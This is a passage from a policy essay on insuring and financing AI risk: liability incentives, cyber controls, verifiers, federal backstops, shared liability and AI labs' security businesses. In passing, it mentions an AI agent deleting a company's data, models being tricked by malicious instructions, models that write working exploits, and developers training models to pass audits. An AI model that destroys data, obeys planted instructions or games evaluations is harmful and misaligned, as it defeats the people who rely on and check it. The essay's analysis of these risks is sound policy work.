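Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are more hopeful that premiums can make firms safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which the Cato Institute published in a shorter version, they argue that insurers often know more about risk than governments do, and lose money if they misjudge it. An insurer can also let firms decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, where a regulator would require it. If sprinklers earn a discount of $5,000 a year, a company that can install them for $3,000 a year will do so,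 but one that would pay $20,000 will not.

Fire insurance shows how competition can produce discounts for safer firms. In 1835, the Rhode Island mill owner Zachariah Allen asked for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer. His insurer refused because it based premiums on the average mill. Allen and other owners then founded their own insurance company, which inspected members' mills and rewarded them for preventing fires.

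The record in motor insurance is mixed. According to Trout, insurers contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the 20th century by funding crash ratings and lobbying for airbags. Better roads, better medicine and drink-driving laws also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to insurers. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states from 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004). They found that wider insurance coverage increased traffic deaths, probably because insured drivers took less care.

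Premiums that depend on how people drive seem to work better. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a programme in which drivers let an American insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount. They estimated that these drivers became about 30% safer while they were monitored. The programme was voluntary, so drivers who chose not to join might have responded differently.

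Workplace injury insurance is another fairly encouraging case. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' engineers improved safety. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that premiums based on past injuries made workplaces safer, especially in larger firms. Firm size matters because a factory with 100 injuries a year can prevent 20 and show its insurer the drop, while a workshop that expects one injury every two years can go a year without one by luck.

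AI shares some features with each of these risks:

| | Fire | Motor | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there many similar losses to learn from? | Yes | Yes | Some, but victims hide many | For small errors, not disasters |
| Do the causes change slowly? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can insurers check precautions? | By inspecting buildings | By monitoring drivers | Partly | By testing models, until they change |
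| Do attackers adapt to precautions? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Can one event hit many policyholders? | In a city-wide fire | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

Overall, AI looks more like cyber risk than like fire or motor risk. But as the analytics firm CyberCube points out, AI can also cause harm while working as designed, without an attacker. Some of these harms, such as wrong answers from customer-service chatbots, happen often enough and cost little enough for an insurer to learn from them. A developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is harder to judge, because years without an accident are weak evidence of how careful the developer is.

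It also matters who buys the insurance. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that a health insurer rarely knows which products its customers use, whereas a manufacturer's liability insurer examines the product's design. Similarly, a clinic's insurer can check what the clinic's AI agent has access to, but the developer's insurer is better placed to ask how well the model resists malicious instructions.

### Would cyber controls have stopped 92% of AI incidents?

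Insurers may be rewarding the wrong precautions if AI incidents have different causes from ordinary break-ins. Erin Kenneally reached this conclusion after examining 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She judged that no standard cyber control would have prevented or much reduced the harm in 329 of them, or 92%, the figure she gave Hinton in November 2026. She judged that controls would have partly helped in the other 28, but would not have fully prevented any of them.

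The arithmetic is correct, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as an AI incident. Kenneally drew on public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Misinformation and deepfakes made up 84% of the incidents RAND sampled from that database, and updating a company's software won't stop a stranger from making a fake video of a politician. If Kenneally's sample had the same mix, about 300 of her 357 incidents would be misinformation or deepfakes, leaving 57. If those 57 included all 28 incidents in which controls would have helped, the share would be about half.

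The result also depends on which controls count as standard. For example, just after the period she studied, an agent at PocketOS accidentally deleted the company's data. Multi-factor authentication would not have prevented this, but narrower permissions and a separate backup probably would have.

Kenneally made a similar comparison in an earlier paper, *Artificial Insurance* (2025). She compared 11 controls that cyber insurers commonly require with 15 types of AI threat, and estimated an average gap of roughly 78%. The largest gaps included copyright and discrimination, which these controls were never meant to address. She based the estimate on expert judgement and described it as groundwork for later quantitative studies.

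By contrast, the cyber insurer Resilience found in its claims data that AI was making familiar attacks such as phishing more effective, but that new kinds of AI attack had not yet become a separate cause of insured losses (reported by Insurance-Canada.ca, 2026). Standard controls still help against familiar attacks. But a cyber insurer mostly sees losses that cyber policies cover, so its data would leave out much of the harm that Kenneally counted.

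The 92% figure is therefore good evidence that cyber questionnaires leave out many kinds of AI harm, but it is not evidence that cyber controls would fail to prevent 92% of companies' financial losses from AI. Insurers should probably keep their existing questions and add new ones about what each AI agent may do, who approves its actions and how the company tests it.

### Monitoring AI agents

Better questions will not help much if the answers soon go out of date. Suppose an insurer sets an exact premium for the firm in the worked example. Six months later the firm replaces its model, and the insurer does not notice until renewal. If the firm drops its precautions as soon as nobody is checking, it spends on them at a yearly rate of 23.0 million for six months and nothing for the next six. Its expected loss rises from 5 million in the first half of the year to 50 million in the second.

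The total of 55 million is much worse than the 33.3 million expected from the same firm without insurance. Insurance would make the firm safer only if the insurer monitored it for about nine months of the year. The example exaggerates the problem, since real precautions don't all lapse at once, but it shows why a yearly inspection may not be enough for AI.

Monitoring agents continuously would help, as it did with the American drivers, because an insurer would notice when a company gave an agent new permissions or turned off its approval step. But an agent's records may contain clients' secrets, and plaintiffs could demand those records after an accident. Companies may refuse to share the records with insurers unless the law limits how others can use them.

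### A national incident database

Insurers also need to know how much each precaution reduces risk. CSIS recommends an anonymous database of voluntary reports on routine incidents, and a law requiring companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Schwarcz and Wolff also support compulsory reporting, although they are much less optimistic about insurance.

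Insurers can't set premiums from a list of incidents alone. Suppose 40% of reported accidents happen at companies that let agents act without approval. If 20% of all companies do this, they have accidents about 2.7 times as often as the rest, but if 40% do, their accident rate is the same as everyone else's. An incident database would therefore also need information about companies that had no accidents, which insurers could supply from their own customer records.

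The database would help more with common accidents than with rare disasters. With 10,000 companies using AI agents, an insurer could tell within a year whether 1% or 3.3% of them have a serious accident, since it would see about 100 accidents in one case and 330 in the other. With five leading developers, it would take 20 years to collect 100 company-years of data. At the same rates, the insurer would then expect either one disaster or about three, which are hard to tell apart. Reports of near misses would help, but somebody would still have to judge how close each came to disaster.

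### Licensed verifiers and audit standards

The non-profit Fathom developed the idea of licensed independent verifiers, which CSIS supports. Fathom also paid for the CSIS paper, so CSIS isn't a neutral judge of the idea. Several governments have adopted or are considering versions of it:

| Proposal | Who grants the licence | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut law, signed in June 2026 | State consumer protection department | A voluntary pilot from July 2027 with up to five verifiers, whose findings count as evidence in court |
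| Ohio bill, in committee in August 2026 | State attorney general | Strong protection from lawsuits over the risks a verifier has checked |
| Draft federal bill, June 2026 | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Checks every six months for large developers of advanced models |

Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks could similarly shop around for a credit rating agency that would rate their products highly. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the state bills forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but a verifier could still win business by being lenient.

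Firms could undermine even fairly strict verifiers by shopping around for a certificate. Suppose an insurer charges a certified firm 10 million and an uncertified one 100 million. A careful firm spends 23 million on care and gets the certificate, so it pays 33 million in total, including the premium. A careless firm spends nothing on care and has a 30% chance of fooling any one verifier. If it tries only one, its expected cost is 73 million, so being careful is much cheaper.

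If the careless firm can secretly try five verifiers whose mistakes are independent, it has an 83% chance of fooling at least one. Its expected premium falls to about 25 million, and being careless becomes cheaper. Making verifiers publish every failed application would largely solve this, because an insurer could charge the higher premium after the first failure. Letting the government or the insurer choose the verifier would also work.

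Ohio's version has a further weakness. Under the bill, a victim could overcome a verified company's legal protection only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hid serious risks. A company that was merely careless after passing the check would probably owe nothing, so its insurer would expect fewer claims and have less reason to offer a discount for any care beyond what the verifier requires.

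Verifiers also need a good standard to check against. AIUC, the specialist insurer, requires outside evaluations every quarter under its own standard, which is often enough to catch many model changes. But Kenneally notes that after at least ten years, insurers and security experts still don't agree on how well ordinary cyber controls work. An AI standard that requires documents could repeat the mistake of the Californian insurer that gave discounts for written policies. A better standard would measure results, such as how often testers can trick an agent into sending them money, and would change its tests regularly so that developers can't simply train their models to pass them.

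## Who pays when losses exceed what a firm can cover?

Even a perfect inspection can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. The judgment-proof developer in the worked example is worth $300 million but could cause a loss of $1,000 million. Because it can pay at most 30% of that loss, it spends $11.0 million on care instead of $23.0 million.

This developer would be no more careful if the possible loss were ten times larger, because it still couldn't lose more than $300 million (all amounts are in millions of dollars):

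| Possible loss | Best spending on care | What the developer spends | Expected loss at that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 11.0 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 11.0 | 333.3 |

In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990), T. Randolph Beard noticed a small effect in the other direction. Money that a poor firm spends on care is money its victims might otherwise have collected, so care is slightly cheaper for the firm. With a 3.3% chance of an accident, the discount is about 3 cents on the dollar.

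Oil drilling provides good evidence that firms take less care when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental damage. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, then improved sharply.

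Some companies deliberately own too little to pay the damages a court might award. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A rich AI developer could do the same by releasing its riskiest model through a subsidiary with few assets.

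### Could the largest developers pay?

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. This happens to match the $300 million in the worked example, but it covers only insurance, and OpenAI would have to pay any losses above it from its own funds. Anthropic is using its own funds for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, although EconoFact notes that it is unclear exactly how much it will pay directly.

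Both companies can now afford losses of this size. Their combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and the settlement is less than a week of that. Revenue isn't spare cash, but neither company would be judgment-proof against the $1 billion loss in the example.

Trout asked in 2025 whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

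A start-up's high valuation is a poor guide to how much victims could collect from it. Much of its value lies in its software and staff, and the staff can leave. A disaster would also make investors less willing to invest more when the company needed it.

Some possible losses are far larger than $20 billion. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. A developer able to raise $50 billion could pay 40% of the hurricane's cost, but only 0.3% of the pandemic's.

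Trout was surprised to conclude that being unable to pay full damages was not the main reason leading developers might take too little care. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because the race for market share matters more to them. This guess rests on intuition rather than evidence, but it fits the companies' finances. However, no developer could cover a loss the size of a pandemic.

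Stricter liability doesn't solve this problem by itself. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, proposes strict liability for developers, partly because no victim or customer could absorb the losses from a catastrophe or insure against them. But the developer may not have enough money to cover them either.

### Why insurers cannot simply pool the risk

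Insurance can usually cover a loss too big for one company, and it works better as the insurer gains customers. If an insurer with 1,000 customers whose risks are independent grows to 4,000, the usual variation in its yearly claims only doubles, so it needs half as much money in reserve per customer.

When customers all use the same flawed model, an insurer needs as much spare capital per customer however many it takes on. In the earlier example, 1,000 such customers claimed $10 billion in a single year, and 4,000 would claim $40 billion. Trout estimates that all US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, but that money also backs their policies for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

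According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers the combined losses from a shared model's failure. It suggests that customers could reduce the risk by keeping a second provider ready, which works only if the backup can take over.

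The insurance market can withstand some failures that hit many firms at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that this cost the 500 largest US companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered 10–20%. Insurers coped without a government rescue. An AI failure could be much worse, but nobody yet has the data to estimate how likely that is.

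### Nuclear power and terrorism

Two US schemes already deal with losses too large for ordinary insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after insurers made clear that they would not fully cover nuclear power stations. It passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002, after the September 11 attacks.

| | Nuclear accidents (Price-Anderson) | Terrorist attacks (TRIA) |
|---|---|---|
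| Private cover | $500 million per site | Each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance covered |
| Shared payments | Every reactor owner pays up to about $166 million per reactor | Above that, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
| Limit | About $16.3 billion | $100 billion a year |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the nuclear industry's shared payments at about $13 billion, a figure that appears to predate a 2023 inflation adjustment. The current maximum is $15.8 billion across about 95 reactors. Owners pay only after an accident, and no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount could take nearly seven years.

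The Price-Anderson Act also limits the nuclear industry's liability to the private cover plus the shared payments. Above that limit, the law provides no automatic payment, although people often describe the government as paying whatever is left. The Act commits Congress to decide what further compensation is necessary. Victims of a $100 billion accident would therefore depend on Congress to cover about $84 billion of their losses.

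Under TRIA, the government pays only if the Treasury certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Suppose an insurer that collected $1 billion in relevant premiums then faces $700 million of claims. It pays the first $200 million, which is a fifth of those premiums, and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. That comes to $300 million, and the government pays the other $400 million. The government charges nothing in advance, but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on business insurance. Congress last renewed the programme in 2019, until the end of 2027.

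### Did these schemes make anyone more careful?

Price-Anderson's shared payments give an owner little direct reason to prevent an accident. An owner with one reactor pays $166 million, about 1% of the industry's bill, whether its own reactor or someone else's causes the disaster. In the worked example, a firm that bears only 1% of the loss spends nothing on care.

Reactor owners have a stronger motive than AI developers to prevent accidents, because an accident can destroy the reactor. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion. An AI developer has less of its own property at risk, because its model and data centres will still work even if the model helps a criminal shut down a power grid.

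Three Mile Island also frightened the rest of the industry. Reactor owners set up an institute that inspects and rates each plant, and Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how its members put pressure on careless owners. The owners also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which gave them a financial reason to listen to the inspectors. Safety improved, but federal regulation also became stricter after 1979, so it is hard to say how much the owners' own arrangements contributed.

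The government used to promise $500 million of its own money for a nuclear accident. It phased this out in favour of the industry's shared payments, partly, according to Trout, because it worried that the promise would make owners careless. Trout counts Price-Anderson and TRIA as successes in getting private companies to take on more of the risk. For nuclear accidents, the growth has come from the shared payments. Private cover has risen from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million, but that is a fall after inflation, since $60 million then is worth about $700 million today.

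TRIA has a worse record of encouraging care. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it a "straight subsidy", and Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that TRIA led insurers to take more risk than those under similar schemes in other rich countries. The study examined insurers' choices, so it doesn't show that office building owners became careless about security.

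The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) did help keep insurance available. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which only about $56 billion was the direct loss of life and property. Most of the rest was due to fear, but insurers also withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects whose loans required it. A government backstop can prevent the damage caused by insurers withdrawing, even if it does nothing to prevent attacks.

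### Charity hazard

A government may rescue victims or an important company after a disaster even if it never promised to. Economists call the carelessness caused by expecting such a rescue "charity hazard". It can affect developers that can afford to pay for the harm they cause, as well as those that can't.

Suppose a developer could pay the full 1,000 in the worked example but expects the government to pay 700 of it. The developer cuts its care from 23.0 to 11.0, and taxpayers' expected cost is 23.3 a year. A government that knows it would step in anyway can do better by setting terms beforehand:

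| Government's policy | Developer's care | Expected loss | Taxpayers' expected cost, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue, and the developer believes it | 23.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Pays 700, free | 11.0 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| Pays losses above 500, for a flat fee of 10 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Pays losses above 300, for a fee equal to the expected payout | 23.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Pays losses above 300, free, if the developer spends 23.0 on care | 23.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |

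The flat fee saves taxpayers money but doesn't affect how much care the developer takes. The increase from 11.0 to 16.1 comes entirely from the larger deductible. A fee that falls as the developer becomes safer works better, but officials would have to measure the risk. Trout notes that the US flood insurance programme has struggled to price its risks, and that Price-Anderson and TRIA aren't designed to charge safer firms less.

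Developers also need to believe that the government will enforce deductibles and conditions. If enforcing a deductible would bankrupt a developer that hospitals rely on, the government may pay the deductible itself. It is safer to collect fees in advance, make the developer set aside money for the deductible, and check its precautions before it releases a model.

Charity hazard doesn't always appear. Trout cites research on American flood insurance suggesting that people who worry enough to buy cover may also take more precautions. But an AI company run by confident founders may not behave this way.

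### A staged federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to design a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses now but wait to put it in place until there is enough data to set the amounts. The backstop would follow the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. Private insurance would pay first, then an industry fund, and the government would pay only what was left.

For the amounts, CSIS cites *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which it says sketches roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. These amounts are close to the nuclear scheme's, and CSIS says the order of payment matters more than the exact figures. Sharing $15.8 billion among five AI developers, who would owe about $3.2 billion each, would be much harder than sharing it among 95 reactors.

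The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe. Inspectors know where every nuclear reactor is, but a flaw in one model could cause losses at thousands of companies, some of which may have misused it. CSIS wants the law to specify which model failures qualify, how large the total loss must be, and which official decides. It cites the drug company Merck, which spent years fighting its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

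CSIS argues that if private insurers turn out to be able to cover AI, the backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. This overlooks charity hazard. In the example, the promise of 700 cuts the developer's care and more than triples the expected loss, even in years when the government pays nothing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* opposes waiting because insurers might suddenly withdraw after a catastrophe, as they did in 2001. Congress could reduce both problems by setting fees and safety conditions when it makes the promise.

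### Compulsory cover and a mutual

Trout favours compulsory insurance only for a few major developers and only for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the developers would buy it from a mutual insurer they own together.

He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurance company that a firm owns and uses only to insure itself. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. If a developer worth $300 million moves $200 million into a captive, its victims can still collect only $300 million, unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers.

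A mutual pools developers' money so that it can cover a loss too large for any one of them. If five developers each have assets of 300 and contribute 200, the mutual can pay for one loss of 1,000. Each member then has a reason to support strict inspections of the others.

But five members are very few for an insurer. Two accidents in a year would cost 2,000, more than the five developers own together. The members are also rivals, so the inspectors would need to keep secrets from the companies that employ them. The nuclear mutual is an imperfect model too, because it mainly insures owners against damage to their own plants and shutdown costs, whereas an AI mutual would have to pay outsiders.

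Weil also supports compulsory insurance, but Trout reports that he would rather have it begin only after the developer has used up its own assets. In the worked example, the developer would pay the first 300 and the insurer the other 700. The following table compares this with full cover for different values of r, the share of any drop in risk that the premium reflects:

| r | Care if the insurer pays all 1,000 | Care if the insurer pays only the last 700 |
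|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 16.1 | 18.7 |
| 100% | 23.0 | 23.0 |

Weil's version never makes this developer less careful than it would be without insurance, even if the insurer knows nothing about the developer's precautions. The drawback is that the insurance pays nothing until the developer is ruined. Trout thinks the fear of bankruptcy can distort how companies behave, so he is less sure that coverage should begin at that point.

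### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability". If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He borrows the idea from the state funds that pay an insurance company's customers when the company fails.

Suppose five equally risky developers each have assets of 300, and one of them causes a loss of 1,000. That developer pays 300, and the other four pay 175 each. The victims receive the full 1,000, whereas today they would receive 300.

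On its own, the rule leaves each developer's spending on care at 11.0, because each can still lose only 300 from its own accident. But it also makes the developers pay for one another's accidents, which raises each developer's total cost from 21.0 to 44.3. If all five agree to spend 23.0 on care, each developer's total cost falls to 33.0. Friedman hopes that savings like this will lead developers to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on audits.

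Such an agreement would need enforcing, because a developer that secretly cut its care back to 11.0 while the others kept to the agreement would reduce its own cost from 33.0 to 28.0. A mutual could help by inspecting each developer and charging careless ones more. Friedman expects developers to form mutuals for this purpose, and suggests exempting their safety agreements from competition law.

Friedman would have riskier developers pay a larger share. He suggests estimating risk from a developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure a developer's size. A company that doubled its spending on security would owe as much as before, so the formula would need to include test results or inspections to reward developers for being careful.

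Shared liability can also bankrupt developers that caused no loss. If two of the five developers each cause a loss of 1,000 in the same year, the other three must cover 1,400 but own only 900, so all five go bankrupt. A yearly limit on payments, like the one for reactor owners, would prevent this, although victims would wait longer for their money.

Friedman considers letting the shared payments begin before the developer at fault is bankrupt if it is close to a discovery that would make AI safer. The developer might then have to repay the others over time. This exception could be expensive, because a developer in trouble would have a strong incentive to claim it was close to such a discovery.

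Investors could provide some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but take their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors put up the money in advance, so it is available even if the developer fails. Specifying the disaster is hard. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that an event that is easy to verify, such as a model going offline, may have little to do with how much money people lose. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

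### When nobody could pay or collect

Each of these schemes works only if somebody survives with enough money to pay and courts or officials can make them do so. A government promise of compensation would be worth very little if an AI catastrophe destroyed most of the economy, and there would be nobody to compensate if it killed everyone.

The punitive damages for near misses that Weil proposes would make developers pay earlier. In the worked example, a catastrophe leaves 700 of the loss unpaid. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes, and better care reduces both by the same percentage. If a court adds punitive damages of 70 for each near miss, the developer's expected cost is

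c + 0.10·e^(−c/10) × (300 + 10 × 70) = c + 100·e^(−c/10)

The developer's total cost is then the same as society's, so it spends 23.0 on care. It can afford damages of 70 for each near miss, though it could never pay 1,000. If the catastrophe would also stop the courts from working, the developer would not pay even the 300, and the damages for each near miss would have to rise to 100.

The assumption that care reduces near misses and catastrophes equally may be wrong. Suppose a developer has ten near misses a year and adds a filter that stops nine of them. Its punitive damages fall by 90%, but the risk of a catastrophe stays the same if one would come from the kind of failure the filter doesn't stop.

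Large damages also give developers a reason to hide near misses. The anonymous incident database that CSIS proposes instead relies on companies reporting problems in exchange for some legal protection. Large damages and the database could coexist if the law required developers to report serious near misses, punished concealment more heavily than the near miss itself, and left routine incidents to the voluntary database.

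Insurers would probably dislike the proposal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, but that scholars disagree about whether this would be good for society. Some US states don't allow insurance against punitive damages, so developers there would have to pay them from their own funds. That would preserve their incentive to take care, but a small developer could still owe more than it has.

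A catastrophe may also come without any near misses. The government could charge the risk-based premium that Trout suggests without waiting for a near miss, even for a disaster so large that the government could never pay a claim. But officials would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If they can't do that with any confidence, they can still require particular safeguards or forbid a developer from training the model.

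## Can security teams pay for themselves by selling their services?

Developers, customers, insurers and governments all have reasons to keep security spending down. A developer's security team might get round this by earning its own money from outside clients. Most companies treat security as a cost centre, which spends money but earns none. Because nothing happens when security works, a manager looking for savings may cut it. A profit centre, which earns revenue, is harder to cut. It may also attract better engineers by offering higher pay and more varied problems, and those engineers can learn from attacks on many companies instead of one.

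In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) imagine "tense conversations" inside OpenAI and Anthropic between people who care most about safety and people who care most about money. They suggest that both groups can agree on cybersecurity.

An older case offers some support for the hope. In 2020, the security company FireEye, which then owned the investigation firm Mandiant, noticed that somebody had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. Its investigators traced the break-in to a back door hidden in software made by SolarWinds. Russian spies had used the same back door against several US government agencies, which had not noticed. FireEye's experience with clients probably helped it catch the spies. But FireEye sold only security, whereas an AI developer makes most of its money from other things.

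### Four things to sell

Consulting means selling experts' time. For instance, experts might break into a client's network and explain how they did it. A consulting business can grow only as fast as it can hire, and an expert working for a client is not protecting the developer's own models.

A security product can have thousands of buyers, and the developer can use it too. After Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its internal systems so that a computer no longer got access just by being on the office network. In 2021 it began selling a version of this as BeyondCorp Enterprise. Google needed the work for its own defence anyway, so selling it diverted little effort from that.

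Certification means selling a judgement that somebody else's system is safe, as some AI insurers do alongside their policies. The value of that judgement depends on how much outsiders trust the certifier, so a developer is badly placed to certify companies that use its own models.

Security can also help a company sell its other products. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, used security as an argument against cheap Chinese models at an Irish government summit. The argument was awkward because OpenAI's own models had broken into four Australian agencies. Still, advertising its security gives a developer a direct reason to protect its own systems, which scanning clients' code may not.

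### What developers sell now

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. According to Transformer's *The Pentagon is already suffering the consequences of banning Anthropic*, the company gave it to a select group instead of the public. This began Project Glasswing, in which companies such as JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft used Claude to look for flaws in widely used software. *AI Labs Could Earn $50 Billion From Cyber Defense in 2027* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader programme for vetted security teams in October and counts more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities so far.

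Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which examines a customer's code, sorts the possible flaws and helps write fixes. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic called cybersecurity a near-term opportunity. It also warned that people can use a model to find and exploit weaknesses (EconoTimes, *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow*, 2026).

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Its Blue level uses OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, such as reviewing code. Its Red level gives approved organisations specialised models that refuse fewer requests, for work such as simulating attacks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes the latest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, as OpenAI's fourth security model of the year. Researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser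 and to write working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, which many servers run on. Google's rival programme is called Fairwind.

OpenAI leaves much of the work with clients to other companies. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* offers partners two arrangements, neither of which gives clients direct access to the models. A security company can build the models into its own product, as CrowdStrike does to assess risks in clients' cloud systems, or a partner's staff can use the models and give the client the results. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including Accenture, IBM and three of the world's largest audit firms (EY, KPMG and PwC).

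Nearly all of these products help clients defend ordinary software. They do not protect OpenAI's or Anthropic's model weights, and only a few, such as a partner's tool for detecting rogue agents, deal with accidents that AI systems cause by themselves. Selling them will fund the developer's own safety work only if managers spend the profits on it.

### How much money is there?

According to EconoTimes, The Economist reported that Friar expects cybersecurity to become a "huge business" for OpenAI within two years. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects AI labs to earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027, Faisal reports. The labs' investor relations teams told SemiAnalysis that several contracts were worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each.

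That forecast looks ambitious. Shao cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the world will spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025. If spending doubled again, AI labs would have to collect about half of it to meet the forecast, although the two firms may not count the same things. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations to use Daybreak. If the labs together had only 2,000 cyber defence customers, each customer would have to pay $25 million on average.

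Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish its revenue or profit from security. Anthropic's filing reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. Both figures cover the whole company, so outsiders can't tell whether its security business makes a profit.

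The prices of AI models give a rough idea of what a client might pay for a security scan. In *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, Forrester found no price list for Daybreak at its launch and expected OpenAI to charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic charged $25 for every million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote, five times the price of its best ordinary model at the time. At those rates, a scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750, or $195,000 a year if a company ran it every week. An ordinary test by human experts costs $50,000 to $150,000, according to Forrester, but happens far less often.

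Forrester expects large companies to keep their existing security tools and pay for Daybreak as well, at $250,000 to more than $2 million for each major body of code. AI may save start-ups money. The co-founder of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, told Dotan and colleagues that Modal had partly replaced expensive outside consultants with AI models. Another founder said that many of the flaws these tools found were in older systems. Demand might therefore jump while companies clean up their old code, then fall.

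Google paid $5.4 billion for the security firm Mandiant in 2022, about 11 times Mandiant's revenue the year before, even though Mandiant was making an operating loss. Good investigators can therefore be valuable to a large company without paying for themselves directly. Microsoft had more financial success, and announced in January 2023 that its security business had brought in over $20 billion in 12 months. But a few months later, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read State Department email. The US panel that investigated called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company should put security ahead of new features.

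Microsoft's case shows that earning $20 billion from selling security doesn't guarantee that a company will protect its own systems well. It doesn't prove that selling security makes a company careless, because Microsoft might have been even less secure without that business.

### The $1 billion programme

A week after the open letter of August 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, along with training and technical support. It gives priority to water systems, electricity grids, local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers. OpenAI wants them to use the whole amount within six months.

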